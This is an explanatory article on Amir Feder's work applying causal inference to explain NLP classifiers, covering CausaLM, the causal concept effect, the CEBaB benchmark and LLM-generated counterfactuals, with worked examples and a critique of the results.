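# Amir Feder on causal inference for explaining NLP models

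## Explaining a text model as a causal question

Much of computer scientist Amir Feder's research applies causal inference, the statistics of estimating what an action changes, to natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language. A text classifier might take a news article and return the probability that its tone is positive, and the people who rely on it often want to know why an article got its score. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) argued in *CausaLM* that a good answer names what in the text caused the prediction. Correlation cannot identify that cause, because when two features of a text usually occur together, both will correlate with the prediction even if only one influences it.

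Feder studied economics, statistics and history before doing a PhD under Roi Reichart at the Technion in Haifa, where he also worked closely with Uri Shalit. He then became a postdoctoral fellow with David Blei at Columbia University and was still there in March 2025, when he taught a session of Columbia Business School's *Workshop on Causality and (Large) Language Models* (2025). For 2025–26, the Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality lists him as assistant professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and part-time research scientist at Google. In the abstract for his talk *Causally-driven ML for Text*, Feder (2023) distrusted models built on correlations because they rely on shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data and encode text too opaquely for scientific use.

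Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), with Feder as last author, put 2,262 everyday dilemmas to 25 language models, and each dilemma to ten people, in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. Where people split evenly, repeated answers from a single model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed more than 83% of the time. The researchers warn that one model advising millions of users would nudge them all in the same direction, but they leave open what an assistant should do instead.

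### Concepts, interventions and effects

In this literature, a concept is a property of a text that people can name, such as its topic, its use of adjectives or the gender of the person described. An analyst can observe a concept by sorting texts by whether they have it. An intervention instead sets the concept to a value from outside, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(C = c). Observing and intervening give different results when there is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. A counterfactual text is the text as it would have been if one concept had differed and all else had stayed the same.

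The usual measure of a cause's strength is the average treatment effect. For a treatment T that is present (1) or absent (0), and an outcome Y, it is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where E is the average over the population. For a drug, this is the average outcome if every patient took it minus the average if none did. Nobody can observe the same patient both ways, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. An analyst who has only records of who happened to take the drug needs assumptions to get round it.

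The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) explains the three standard assumptions of causal inference using the example of an online forum. The forum shows a male or female icon beside each post, and the question is whether the female icon reduces the number of likes a post gets.

- Ignorability: the treatment a post gets is independent of the likes it would receive under either icon. This fails if only experienced users change the default male icon, because experienced users also write better-liked posts.
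- Positivity: at every value of the confounders, both treatments have some chance of occurring. This fails if every experienced user shows the female icon, since the analyst then has no experienced users with the male icon to compare them with.
- Consistency: the outcome observed under a treatment is the outcome that treatment would produce, with no hidden versions of it. This fails if red and blue female icons draw different numbers of likes and nobody recorded the colour.

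Flipping a coin for each post's icon would secure the first two but not the third. Without the coin, the analyst has to measure the confounders, X, and assume that there are no others. Then

E[Y | do(T = a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y | T = a, X = x]

The right-hand side averages the outcome under treatment a within each level of the confounder, then weights those averages by how common each level is. All of its terms are observable.

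Positivity is especially hard to satisfy with text. If a vector of numbers captures a text well enough to account for its confounders, the treatment can usually be predicted from it too, which leaves treated texts with no comparable untreated ones. A less detailed vector restores the overlap but leaves confounding uncontrolled. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Feder's group, addresses this trade-off by removing information about the treatment from the vector before estimating the effect. In the paper's simulations, this brought the estimates much closer to the truth.

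### One gap, two causal graphs

The running example in the CausaLM paper is a sentiment classifier for political articles, in which the politician under discussion and the author's choice of adjectives tend to go together. Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to articles with positive adjectives and 0.3 to articles without them, whoever the politician is. Positive adjectives appear in 80% of the articles on politician A and 20% of those on politician B. The average scores are then

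A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Among articles with positive adjectives, both politicians get 0.9, and among the rest, both get 0.3. The politician therefore has no effect when adjectives are held fixed. Positive adjectives add 0.6 for either politician, and the share of articles containing them differs by 0.6 between the two, so the averages differ by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An analyst who looks only at these averages may well suspect the classifier of political bias.

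What the 0.36 means depends on the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences.

Suppose first that the writer's outlook drives both choices, so that writers with one outlook prefer to write about A and also praise more freely. Outlook is then a confounder. If an editor assigned politicians by coin flip, writers would still use positive adjectives as often as before. With equally many articles on each politician to begin with, half of the articles on each would then contain positive adjectives, and the average score would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for both. The politician therefore has no effect on the score, and the whole gap is due to confounding.

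Suppose instead that the politician influences the choice of adjectives, because A does things that writers of every outlook admire. Assigning A to an article then raises the chance of positive adjectives from 20% to 80%, which raises the expected score by 0.36, the average treatment effect. All of this effect is indirect, through the adjectives, and the direct effect is still zero. An analyst who held the adjectives fixed would correctly find no direct effect but would miss the total effect.

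Both graphs produce the same articles and the same scores, so more data of this kind cannot show which is correct. The analyst has to know, or assume, how the articles were written. Feder and colleagues accept in the CausaLM paper that any such graph is an approximation and may be wrong. They argue that the alternative also rests on assumptions, since an analyst who controls for nothing in effect assumes that there is nothing to control for. That seems right, although the resulting estimate is still no better than the graph behind it.

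Some causal graphs make the question unanswerable. The same paper gives the example of a clinical note in which a patient's depression alone determines the doctor's recommendation, and the recommendation alone determines what the note says. There can then be no note in which the depression differs but the recommendation stays the same.

### The causal concept effect

The step from patients and forum posts to the inside of a prediction came in Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, which Feder wrote with Yash Goyal, Uri Shalit and Been Kim. They worked with images. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is present or absent, they defined the causal concept effect as

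CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average treatment effect with the concept as treatment and the classifier's output as outcome. The averages are over images from a particular generating process, so the same classifier can have a different CaCE for street photographs than for studio shots. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is false for mutually exclusive concepts.

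Their motivating example is a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A classifier might detect bicycles without using the cars, so editing the cars out would barely change its output. A correlational method could still report "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

They tested this on images they fully controlled. Each image held one bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but in the training images 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. When the researchers recoloured each test bar and ran the classifier again, its predictions did not change, so the CaCE of colour was 0. TCAV, an earlier method that scores a concept's importance from the network's internal representations, gave colour 1.0. When the researchers raised the imbalance to 99%, the classifier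 did come to depend on colour, with a CaCE of 0.58. TCAV again gave 1.0, so its score did not distinguish the classifier that ignored colour from the one that relied on it substantially.

Outside such toy settings, the counterfactual is hard to obtain because nobody can simply repaint the image, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. On the 99% bars, one version of the procedure, which generates both images from scratch, gave a nearly exact estimate of 0.59. Another, which starts from a real image and flips its colour, gave 0.30, about half the true value.

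### Three places to intervene

A researcher can run a trained classifier on a text, change something and run it again, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the fundamental problem of causal inference therefore does not arise, since they can produce the model's output under any intervention. Given the true counterfactual text, an analyst could calculate the effect by subtracting one output from the other, without assuming ignorability or positivity.

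That text is missing. Researchers can inspect how the model gets from text to prediction, but not how the author turned the concept into text. Changing which politician an article is about takes more than changing the name. Feder and colleagues note in a footnote to CausaLM that a classifier could probably still identify the politician with the name deleted. Researchers can intervene at three points.

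The most direct place to intervene is the text itself. A program can find and delete every adjective, but for most other concepts a person or a language model has to rewrite the passage. In a recent variant, Feldman and colleagues wanted to know, among other things, what makes a public comment at a council meeting seem civil. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features, and turned single features up or down while the model was writing. They call the results "quasi-counterfactuals" because the adjustment usually changes related properties as well. In 2021, CausaLM still described realistic generated text as out of reach in most cases. Language models can now write fluently enough, but it is still hard to change one concept while keeping everything else constant.

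A second option is to change the representation, the vector of numbers that a language model produces from a text and that a classifier uses to make its prediction. CausaLM does this by training a second copy of the language model whose representation contains no information about the chosen concept.

The third is the network's internal parts, which is where Vig and colleagues intervened. Their method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, as the politician's effect passed through the adjectives in the second graph above. Here the intermediate variable is a neuron or an attention head, which sets how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the opening "The nurse said that", and it assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing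 "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, which they define as the proportional change in this ratio, was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its original value. They tested attention heads the same way, using longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on just 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

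GPT-2 is far behind current models, but the same operation can also be applied to newer ones. Feldman and colleagues adjusted internal features in three open models from 2024. Feder and his co-authors had other reservations about the 2020 work. It depends on sentence pairs that someone has to construct by hand, and it traces where an effect travels in the network, whereas they wanted to know how much an abstract concept matters to the prediction.

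An older and simpler kind of explanation also uses attention, listing the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. In their survey, Feder and colleagues object that these weights belong to individual words and so cannot express a concept such as topic or tone, and that they can mislead even about words. The second point is disputed, and the CausaLM paper cites work on both sides. A more basic, causal objection is that looking up an attention weight is only an observation, whereas Vig and colleagues changed the weights and measured the effect on the output.

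Word-level perturbation does intervene, since it deletes or replaces words and records how the prediction changes. The survey objects that it often produces implausible texts and cannot estimate the effect of a concept that belongs to a whole sentence. CausaLM grants that deleting the adjectives from an article literally measures what those words contribute, but the writer's approval also shows in other ways, which the deletion leaves in place. CausaLM also describes a harder case in medicine, where a classifier may have learned to treat one doctor's long-winded style as a sign of depression. Replacing the long words with short synonyms to test for this may also change the clinical content, and no check can show in advance whether it will.

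## How CausaLM measures the effect of a concept

When Feder and colleagues submitted the CausaLM paper in June 2020, they saw no practical way to obtain counterfactual texts in general. Rewriting by hand was too slow and costly for a large dataset, and text generators could rarely change one property of a text while keeping the rest. The researchers therefore left the text unchanged and altered its representation.

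A counterfactual representation must lead to the same prediction for two texts that differ only in the chosen concept, and it must treat every other concept as the original representation did. The second requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as turning every text into the same vector, which would remove the information about adjectives along with everything else.

### Training a concept out of BERT

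The analyst first draws a causal graph of the concepts that shape the text, then picks a treated concept and one or more control concepts from the graph. For the political articles, adjectives could be the treated concept and the politician could be the control concept.

The next step is to retrain a language model. Feder and colleagues used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Their version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and is tiny by current standards. BERT originally learned from books and Wikipedia through two exercises: filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM continues both exercises on the classifier's own training texts and adds two more, predicting the control concept and predicting the treated concept. The combined loss, the measure of error that guides the training, is

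L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L_mlm(i) + L_nsp(i) + L_cc(i) − λ · L_tc(i) ]

Here n is the number of training examples and i indexes them. L_mlm is the error in filling in hidden words, L_nsp the error in predicting whether one sentence follows another, L_cc the error in predicting the control concept, and L_tc the error in predicting the treated concept. The minus sign rewards BERT for making the treated concept hard to predict. The weight λ sets the strength of this reward, and the researchers set it to 1 throughout.

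Minimising this formula directly would not be enough to remove the treated concept from BERT. The total would also fall if the small predictor on top of BERT, which predicts the concept, became less accurate while BERT kept all the information. Gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed for a different purpose, prevents this. Neural networks learn by passing correction signals, called gradients, backwards from the output. The predictor is updated with its gradients as usual, so it gets better at detecting the concept. The gradients are then multiplied by −λ before they reach BERT, so BERT's parameters move in the direction that makes detection harder. If this works, even a well-trained predictor does no better than chance.

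The exercise depends on the concept. For adjectives, the researchers hid every adjective in a text along with an equal number of other words, and the predictor had to identify which gaps had held adjectives. The control exercise was to label the part of speech of each remaining word. When the treated concept was the gender of the person described, the control concept was race, and vice versa.

Finally, the researchers train one classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the altered BERT, using the same labelled texts, and run both on a test set. The estimated effect, TReATE, is

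TReATE = (1/|I|) Σᵢ ‖ z(f(φ′(xᵢ))) − z(f(φ(xᵢ))) ‖

In this formula, I is the test set, |I| is the number of texts in it and xᵢ is one of those texts. The ordinary representation is φ and the counterfactual one is φ′. The classifier f can use either, although in practice it has two separately trained versions. The list of probabilities it gives to the possible classes is z. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. If the probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the text contributes 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. With two classes, a change of 0.2 in one probability counts as 0.4, because the other probability changes by the same amount.

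### Data with a known answer

To test the estimates, Feder and colleagues needed texts for which they had counterfactuals. The first set consists of film and product reviews, labelled positive or negative. A program deleted the adjectives, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table".

The second set, the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), contains 33,738 sentences built from 42 templates, and the classifier has to identify the mood. For the sentence "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterfactual replaces "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he", while the race counterfactual replaces "Sara" with "Nia". The names come from lists tagged as male or female and as African-American or European. An older corpus used sentences so short that a classifier could memorise which emotion word went with which label, so the researchers lengthened the templates and added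 ambiguous emotion words and filler sentences that hint at the label.

CausaLM uses three versions of each dataset, called balanced, gentle and aggressive, in which the link between concept and label gets progressively stronger. In the balanced EEEC data, names are random. In the gentle gender version, 90% of the joyful sentences have women's names, while the angry, sad and fearful ones are evenly split. In the aggressive version, women's names appear in 90% of the joyful sentences and only 10% of the others. For the reviews, the gentle version leaves out the negative reviews richest in adjectives, and the aggressive version also leaves out the positive reviews with the fewest. The correlation between adjectives and label is 0.056 in the balanced version, 0.4 in the gentle and 0.76 in the aggressive.

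The true effect is the average absolute change in the ordinary classifier's probabilities between a test text and its counterfactual. The table compares it with TReATE and two other methods, CONEXP and INLP.

| Concept | Version | True effect | TReATE | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
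| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

TReATE is always within 0.039 of the true effect, and it clearly identifies the classifiers that had learned to rely heavily on race or adjectives. Feder and colleagues conclude that it estimates the effect successfully regardless of the level of bias.

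That is too generous for small effects. The balanced gender estimate is 45% too high, and the balanced race estimate is more than three times the true value. TReATE also gets the order of the two smaller race effects wrong. The true effect nearly doubles from the balanced to the gentle version, but the estimate falls slightly. Someone checking a classifier for bias will often be looking for effects of about this size.

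The adjective results look better, but they meet a narrow standard, because the researchers calculated the true effect by deletion, a method whose shortcomings they had pointed out.

In the balanced gender experiment, gender has an effect of 0.086 even though names and moods are unrelated in the training data. The researchers infer that BERT already carried information about gender that influenced the classifier.

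### Checking what the training removed

An analyst working with real data doesn't know the true effect, so Feder and colleagues suggest two checks that need no counterfactual texts. The first is to train a new classifier to predict the treated concept from the altered representation. With ordinary BERT, such classifiers were very accurate, in some cases reaching almost 100%. With the altered BERT, accuracy for gender fell to just above chance, and accuracy for race and topic fell nearly as far. The second check is to do the same for the control concept, which should remain easy to predict. Accuracy there dropped by only 2 to 10 percentage points.

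The researchers acknowledge that these checks have limits. The checks show what a particular classifier can extract from the representation, which may be less than what it contains, and they cover only the controls that someone thought to test. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, cite earlier work from 2018 as evidence that this kind of adversarial training does not remove a concept completely. Feder and colleagues cite the same work for a different problem, that gradient reversal can interfere with the main task, and respond that they finish the removal before training the classifier. This addresses the interference but not any information that remains. If the second classifier can still use traces of the concept, TReATE will tend to be too low.

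The researchers had no counterfactuals for topics, since nobody can delete a review's topic and leave a sensible review. They used a statistical model that groups words into 50 topics, and found that removing the topic most typical of book reviews had its largest effect on book reviews. In the aggressive version, the effect was 0.656 for book reviews and at most 0.181 in the other four categories. This is consistent with a real effect of topic, but the topic's leading words include "boring", "slow" and "good", so the training probably removed some sentiment too.

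### Why the baselines did so badly

CONEXP subtracts the average prediction for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Goyal and colleagues had proposed it as a comparison for their causal measure. In the example of the two politicians, CONEXP is the gap of 0.36, which could be entirely due to confounding. Feder and colleagues present its poor results as the failure of a method based on correlation.

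Judging by the formulas, another reason may be that CONEXP keeps the direction of a change, while TReATE and the true effect measure only its size. Suppose that changing a concept raises one review's probability of being positive by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2. Both class probabilities change by 0.2 in each review, so each review contributes 0.4 to the true effect, and the average is 0.4. CONEXP averages the predictions before comparing them, so the two changes cancel and the result is 0. The causal concept effect, as Goyal and colleagues defined it, also keeps the direction and would be 0 here too.

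The balanced gender data show that this matters. Names there are random, so there should be no confounding, and a simple comparison of averages ought to give the right answer for the average signed effect. CONEXP still gives 0.02 where the true effect is 0.086. Apart from chance variation, the gap must come from the different way of averaging. The same probably applies to the adjectives, since deleting them could easily make praise sound weaker and criticism milder. A fair test of correlation against causation would have used the same kind of average for every method. (The CONEXP figure for balanced race is doubtful in any case, because the paper prints its confidence interval as running from 0.02 down to 0.014.)

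INLP (iterative nullspace projection) instead overestimates the effect. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to remove bias from representations. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the part of the representation that the classifier relies on, and repeats. Feder and colleagues used it in place of their altered BERT and got a race effect of 0.591 on the balanced data, 42 times the true value. They suggest that INLP loses information about other concepts because it has no control concepts to preserve.

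That may be part of the explanation, but the appendix of the CausaLM paper suggests another. The INLP figures come from a logistic regression, a simple linear model that uses one summary vector for the whole text. The original classifier had a neural layer that also uses the vectors of the individual words. The two classifiers could give different probabilities even if INLP had removed nothing.

### Two training runs

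CausaLM has a milder form of the same problem. The true effect comes from running one classifier on two texts, whereas TReATE comes from running two separately trained classifiers on one text. Separate training runs give somewhat different classifiers for reasons unrelated to the concept. Since the formula counts every change as positive, these differences do not average out over many texts. They could explain why TReATE is too high when the true effect is small.

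Feder and colleagues defined a suitable control. They trained another BERT on the same texts, but only to fill in hidden words, so that it kept the concept. Comparing a classifier built on this model with the original would show how large an "effect" appears even when the concept is not removed. They say they computed this comparison, but they give no figures for it. They report only, in a footnote, that related measures hardly changed when this model replaced ordinary BERT. This suggests that extra exposure to the texts does not explain the results, but it doesn't show how much two runs differ.

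The confidence intervals reflect variation between test texts, so they don't show how much of a small estimate is noise from training. The paper lists a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Repeating the training with several seeds would have measured that noise.

### Removing a concept or changing its value

CausaLM can remove gender from a representation, but it cannot change it from female to male. This makes little difference for adjectives, since their true effect also comes from removing them. For gender and race, the true effect comes from swapping one value for the other, so CausaLM's estimate can differ from it even if the method works perfectly.

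Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 0.6 probability of joy with a woman's name, 0.4 with a man's, and 0.5 with no information about gender. Swapping the name changes the probability by 0.2, but removing gender changes it by only 0.1. When both genders are equally common, removing gender has on average half the effect of swapping it, as long as the prediction without gender lies between the other two. In the balanced gender data, half the true effect is 0.043, but TReATE was 0.125. If the predictions follow this pattern, about two thirds of that estimate comes from something other than gender. The close match between TReATE and the true effect on EEEC is therefore weaker support for the method than it appears.

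Lemberger and Saillenfest developed a way to change a concept's value in a text's representation. They split the representation into a part from which a linear classifier could predict the concept and a remainder from which it could not. They keep the remainder and replace the first part with a prediction based on the remainder, using a regression fitted to real texts with the desired value. The method can therefore test each value in turn and show which groups a classifier disadvantages. They also built an extended dataset, EEEC+, in which a concept has more than two values.

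Their approach also avoids the problem of separate training runs, because it applies the same classifier to both vectors. It takes little compute, whereas CausaLM has to retrain the language model for every new concept, which outsiders cannot do with a closed commercial model. Its main weakness is that it assumes the concept is encoded linearly. A more complex classifier might still find traces of the old value in the remainder, and Lemberger and Saillenfest describe removing non-linear information as a largely unsolved problem.

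### Choosing the controls

Every CausaLM estimate depends on which concepts the analyst chooses to preserve. The researchers tested this with the topic most typical of film reviews. Adding a second control topic lowered the estimated effect from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced version and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle one, and left it almost unchanged in the aggressive one. They interpret the decreases as a sign that the first estimates included some confounding. The changes are small, but a third or fourth control might matter more, and no test can show that the list of controls is complete.

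Feder and colleagues defend choosing controls in the same way as they defend drawing a causal graph. An analyst who skips the step still makes assumptions, but leaves them unstated. Writing the assumptions down lets other people dispute them and lets the analyst check whether training preserved a given control. In medicine, a doctor can help draw the graph, but ordinary language often has no comparable expert, which makes the choice of controls harder to defend.

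The training also cannot fully preserve a control concept that the treated concept influences. For example, if depression is one of several conditions that influence a doctor's recommendation, TReATE for depression includes the effect that depression has through the recommendation.

### Names as a stand-in for race

The race experiments replace one name with another, such as Sara with Nia. Names can also suggest age, class or religion, so the measured effect may not be due to race alone. The researchers drew each replacement at random from a list, so some of the effect may also come from the individual names. Swapping Sara for another name on the European list would show how much. The true effect in the balanced data is only 0.014, so even a small contribution from individual names could matter.

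Feder and colleagues' survey cites Issa Kohler-Hausmann, as well as Alex Hanna and colleagues, who question whether race can be treated as a variable that someone could set. A person's race is tied to their history and to how others treat them, so it is unclear what it would mean to change it and keep everything else the same. The survey also mentions a 2017 proposal by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues to study observable proxies, such as names, instead. On that approach, the EEEC experiments measure how a classifier responds to names that people associate with a racial group. This claim is narrower than one about the effect of race itself, but the data can support it, and it is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a system would treat two otherwise identical texts differently because of a name.

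## Testing explanations against rewritten texts

The CausaLM experiments used counterfactuals that a program could make by deleting adjectives or swapping names in templates. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write counterfactuals. Feder is one of the eight authors, who are credited equally, of the resulting benchmark, *CEBaB*, which starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable.

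Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food sound bad or leaving it out, and had to keep everything else the same. The four concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is labelled positive, negative, or unknown if the review expresses no view on it. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

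That check can still miss a bad edit. One pair in the paper's random sample is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the majority labels, the first is negative about ambiance and the second expresses no view of it, so the two differ only in ambiance. But their ratings are one star and five stars, because the overall opinion has changed. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same edit, and most of the resulting ratings were within a star of each other.

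### Scoring one pair of reviews

The causal concept effect is an average over many texts. For a single review x and its rewrite x′, Abraham and colleagues estimate the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) as

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

where f gives the classifier's probability for each of the five star ratings. One real pair is "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and "The food was above average, but the service was terrible". People gave the first two stars and the second three. With invented probabilities for the classifier, the effect might be

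f(x) = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0)

f(x′) = (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0)

ICaCE = (−0.1, −0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0)

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without using x′. Approx, the simplest method in the paper, looks for another real review with the wanted labels: good food, bad service and nothing about ambiance or noise. If the classifier gives that review (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0), the estimated effect is (−0.2, −0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0).

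The error score is the average distance between the two effects over all test pairs:

Error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist(ICaCE(x, x′), E(x, c′))

Here D is the set of pairs, c′ is the concept's new value and E is the method's estimate. The researchers use three distances. L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, is 0.37 in the example. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two effects, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. It is 0.19 in the example. The norm difference compares only their sizes, which are 0.58 and 0.63, so it is 0.05.

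### A simple baseline does best

These are the errors for a five-star classifier built on BERT, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
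| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four labels, then changes one label. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts. Abraham and colleagues judge Approx the best method overall. It is clearly ahead on size and level with INLP on direction, although the S-Learner has the lowest L2 error. CausaLM does not lead on any measure and does no better than a random guess on size.

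The researchers call Approx naive and take its success as a sign that the field needs better methods. But Approx is also a basic causal method, because it holds the possible confounders fixed by matching on the other three concepts. CEBaB's causal graph has no other named concepts to control for. CONEXP, which holds nothing fixed, does worse on all three measures.

CausaLM ranks first once in the appendix, with an L2 error of 0.53 on an LSTM (an older type of network) that sorted reviews into three classes. Its cosine distance there was 1.00 and its norm difference was 0.52. This result means little, because a method that estimated almost no effect for any review would get similar figures.

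### Was the comparison fair to CausaLM?

Approx and the S-Learner are given the direction of the concept change, and they use predicted labels for all four concepts. CausaLM has neither, and because it can only remove a concept, it cannot represent a change from bad food to good. Changes between positive and negative account for 3,841 of the 9,768 edit pairs in the full dataset. Abraham and colleagues also suspect that staying close to the original classifier helps, as Approx and INLP do, whereas CausaLM trains a new one.

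The settings may also have hurt CausaLM. The weight λ on removing the concept was 0.1, whereas Feder and colleagues had used 1. They had also designed the method to estimate an average effect, but CEBaB scores it on each review.

It is harder to blame the benchmark for CausaLM's results because INLP scored better on L2 and cosine distance, even though it also can only remove concepts and does not account for the direction of change. This fits the suspicion about the new classifier.

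INLP did very badly in CausaLM's tests, which measured only the size of an effect. On CEBaB, its error in estimating size is also worse than that of a random guess. INLP is better at estimating an effect's direction, but this depends on the classifier, since its cosine distance for GPT-2 was 1.00.

The comparison is fair for someone who has labelled reviews and wants to choose a method, but it is a weaker test of whether counterfactual representations can work. A better test would have been to score only the pairs in which a concept disappears, with λ at its original value.

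### Learning from the rewrites

None of these methods had used CEBaB's rewrites for training. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) did so in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. Feder was not an author, but four of the five authors had worked on CEBaB. Wu and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to match the original's output on ordinary reviews, and to predict the original's output on a rewritten review from only the unedited review and an instruction.

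In one version, the instruction is an extra symbol at the end of the text that means, for example, "food becomes negative". In the other, the researchers run the copy on a different review that is negative about the food, then insert part of its internal state, a block of 192 numbers in BERT's tenth layer, into its run on the original text. Only that block carries information about the change, so training forces the copy to store information about food there.

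With the human rewrites, the first version cut the L2 error for BERT from 0.74, the best earlier result, to 0.45, and the cosine distance from 0.59 to 0.35. When the researchers replaced the rewrites with real reviews that had the right labels, the L2 error was 0.63 and the cosine distance was 0.46, both still lower than for any earlier method. Extra data alone does not explain the gain, because adding the human rewrites to the S-Learner's training lowered its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73. But every classifier needs its own proxy.

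Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write the counterfactual and ran the original classifier on the result. When the prompt included human rewrites as examples, this method did nearly as well as the proxies and sometimes better. For the LSTM, its L2 error was 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the version with transplanted states.

### Language models as editors

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), with Feder as third author, made this the main method in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. Their prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. It can also name mediators (concepts through which the effect passes) that are allowed to change. The analyst must still supply the causal graph.

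They tested the method on CEBaB with five classifiers, the largest of them Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Averaged over the three distances, the error was 0.30 for ChatGPT with a few examples, 0.32 for ChatGPT without any, and 0.58 for Approx. The best editor, with an error of 0.28, was T5, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on CEBaB's human rewrites.

Writing a new text for every question is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also improved the matching. They trained an encoder, a network that turns each review into a vector, to place a review close to correct rewrites of it and to real reviews with suitable labels, and further from reviews with other labels and rewrites that changed the wrong concept. ChatGPT wrote the rewrites for training, but the finished system only searches existing reviews and can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating text. Its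 error was 0.52, or 0.46 when it averaged ten matches. Adding the human rewrites to the pool reduced the error to 0.09. The encoder can therefore find the right text when it is available, but an ordinary collection of reviews seldom contains it.

Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, meaning that they rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. Methods that use only observed data can't guarantee this, because adding a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the explanation. The proof for counterfactuals holds only if the approximate texts give the right prediction on average, so it doesn't cover poor rewrites.

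CausaLM was built to work without rewritten texts, but language models can now write them. For most users, this removes the main reason to retrain a model for each concept. The rewrites can still be wrong, and their fluency makes mistakes harder to notice.

The editor sometimes changes a second concept. Gat and colleagues used separate classifiers to find and discard such rewrites before training their encoder. An encoder trained without this filter learned to rank faulty rewrites above valid matches.

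Stereotypes in the rewrites are harder to filter out. For a second benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite tweets as if people of a different age, gender or job had written them. Its version of a feminist tweet by a teenage girl begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". If a classifier's output changes on this version, the cause may be the slang rather than the writer's gender. GPT-4's rewrites also served as the correct answers in this benchmark, so a method could score well by reproducing the same stereotypes.

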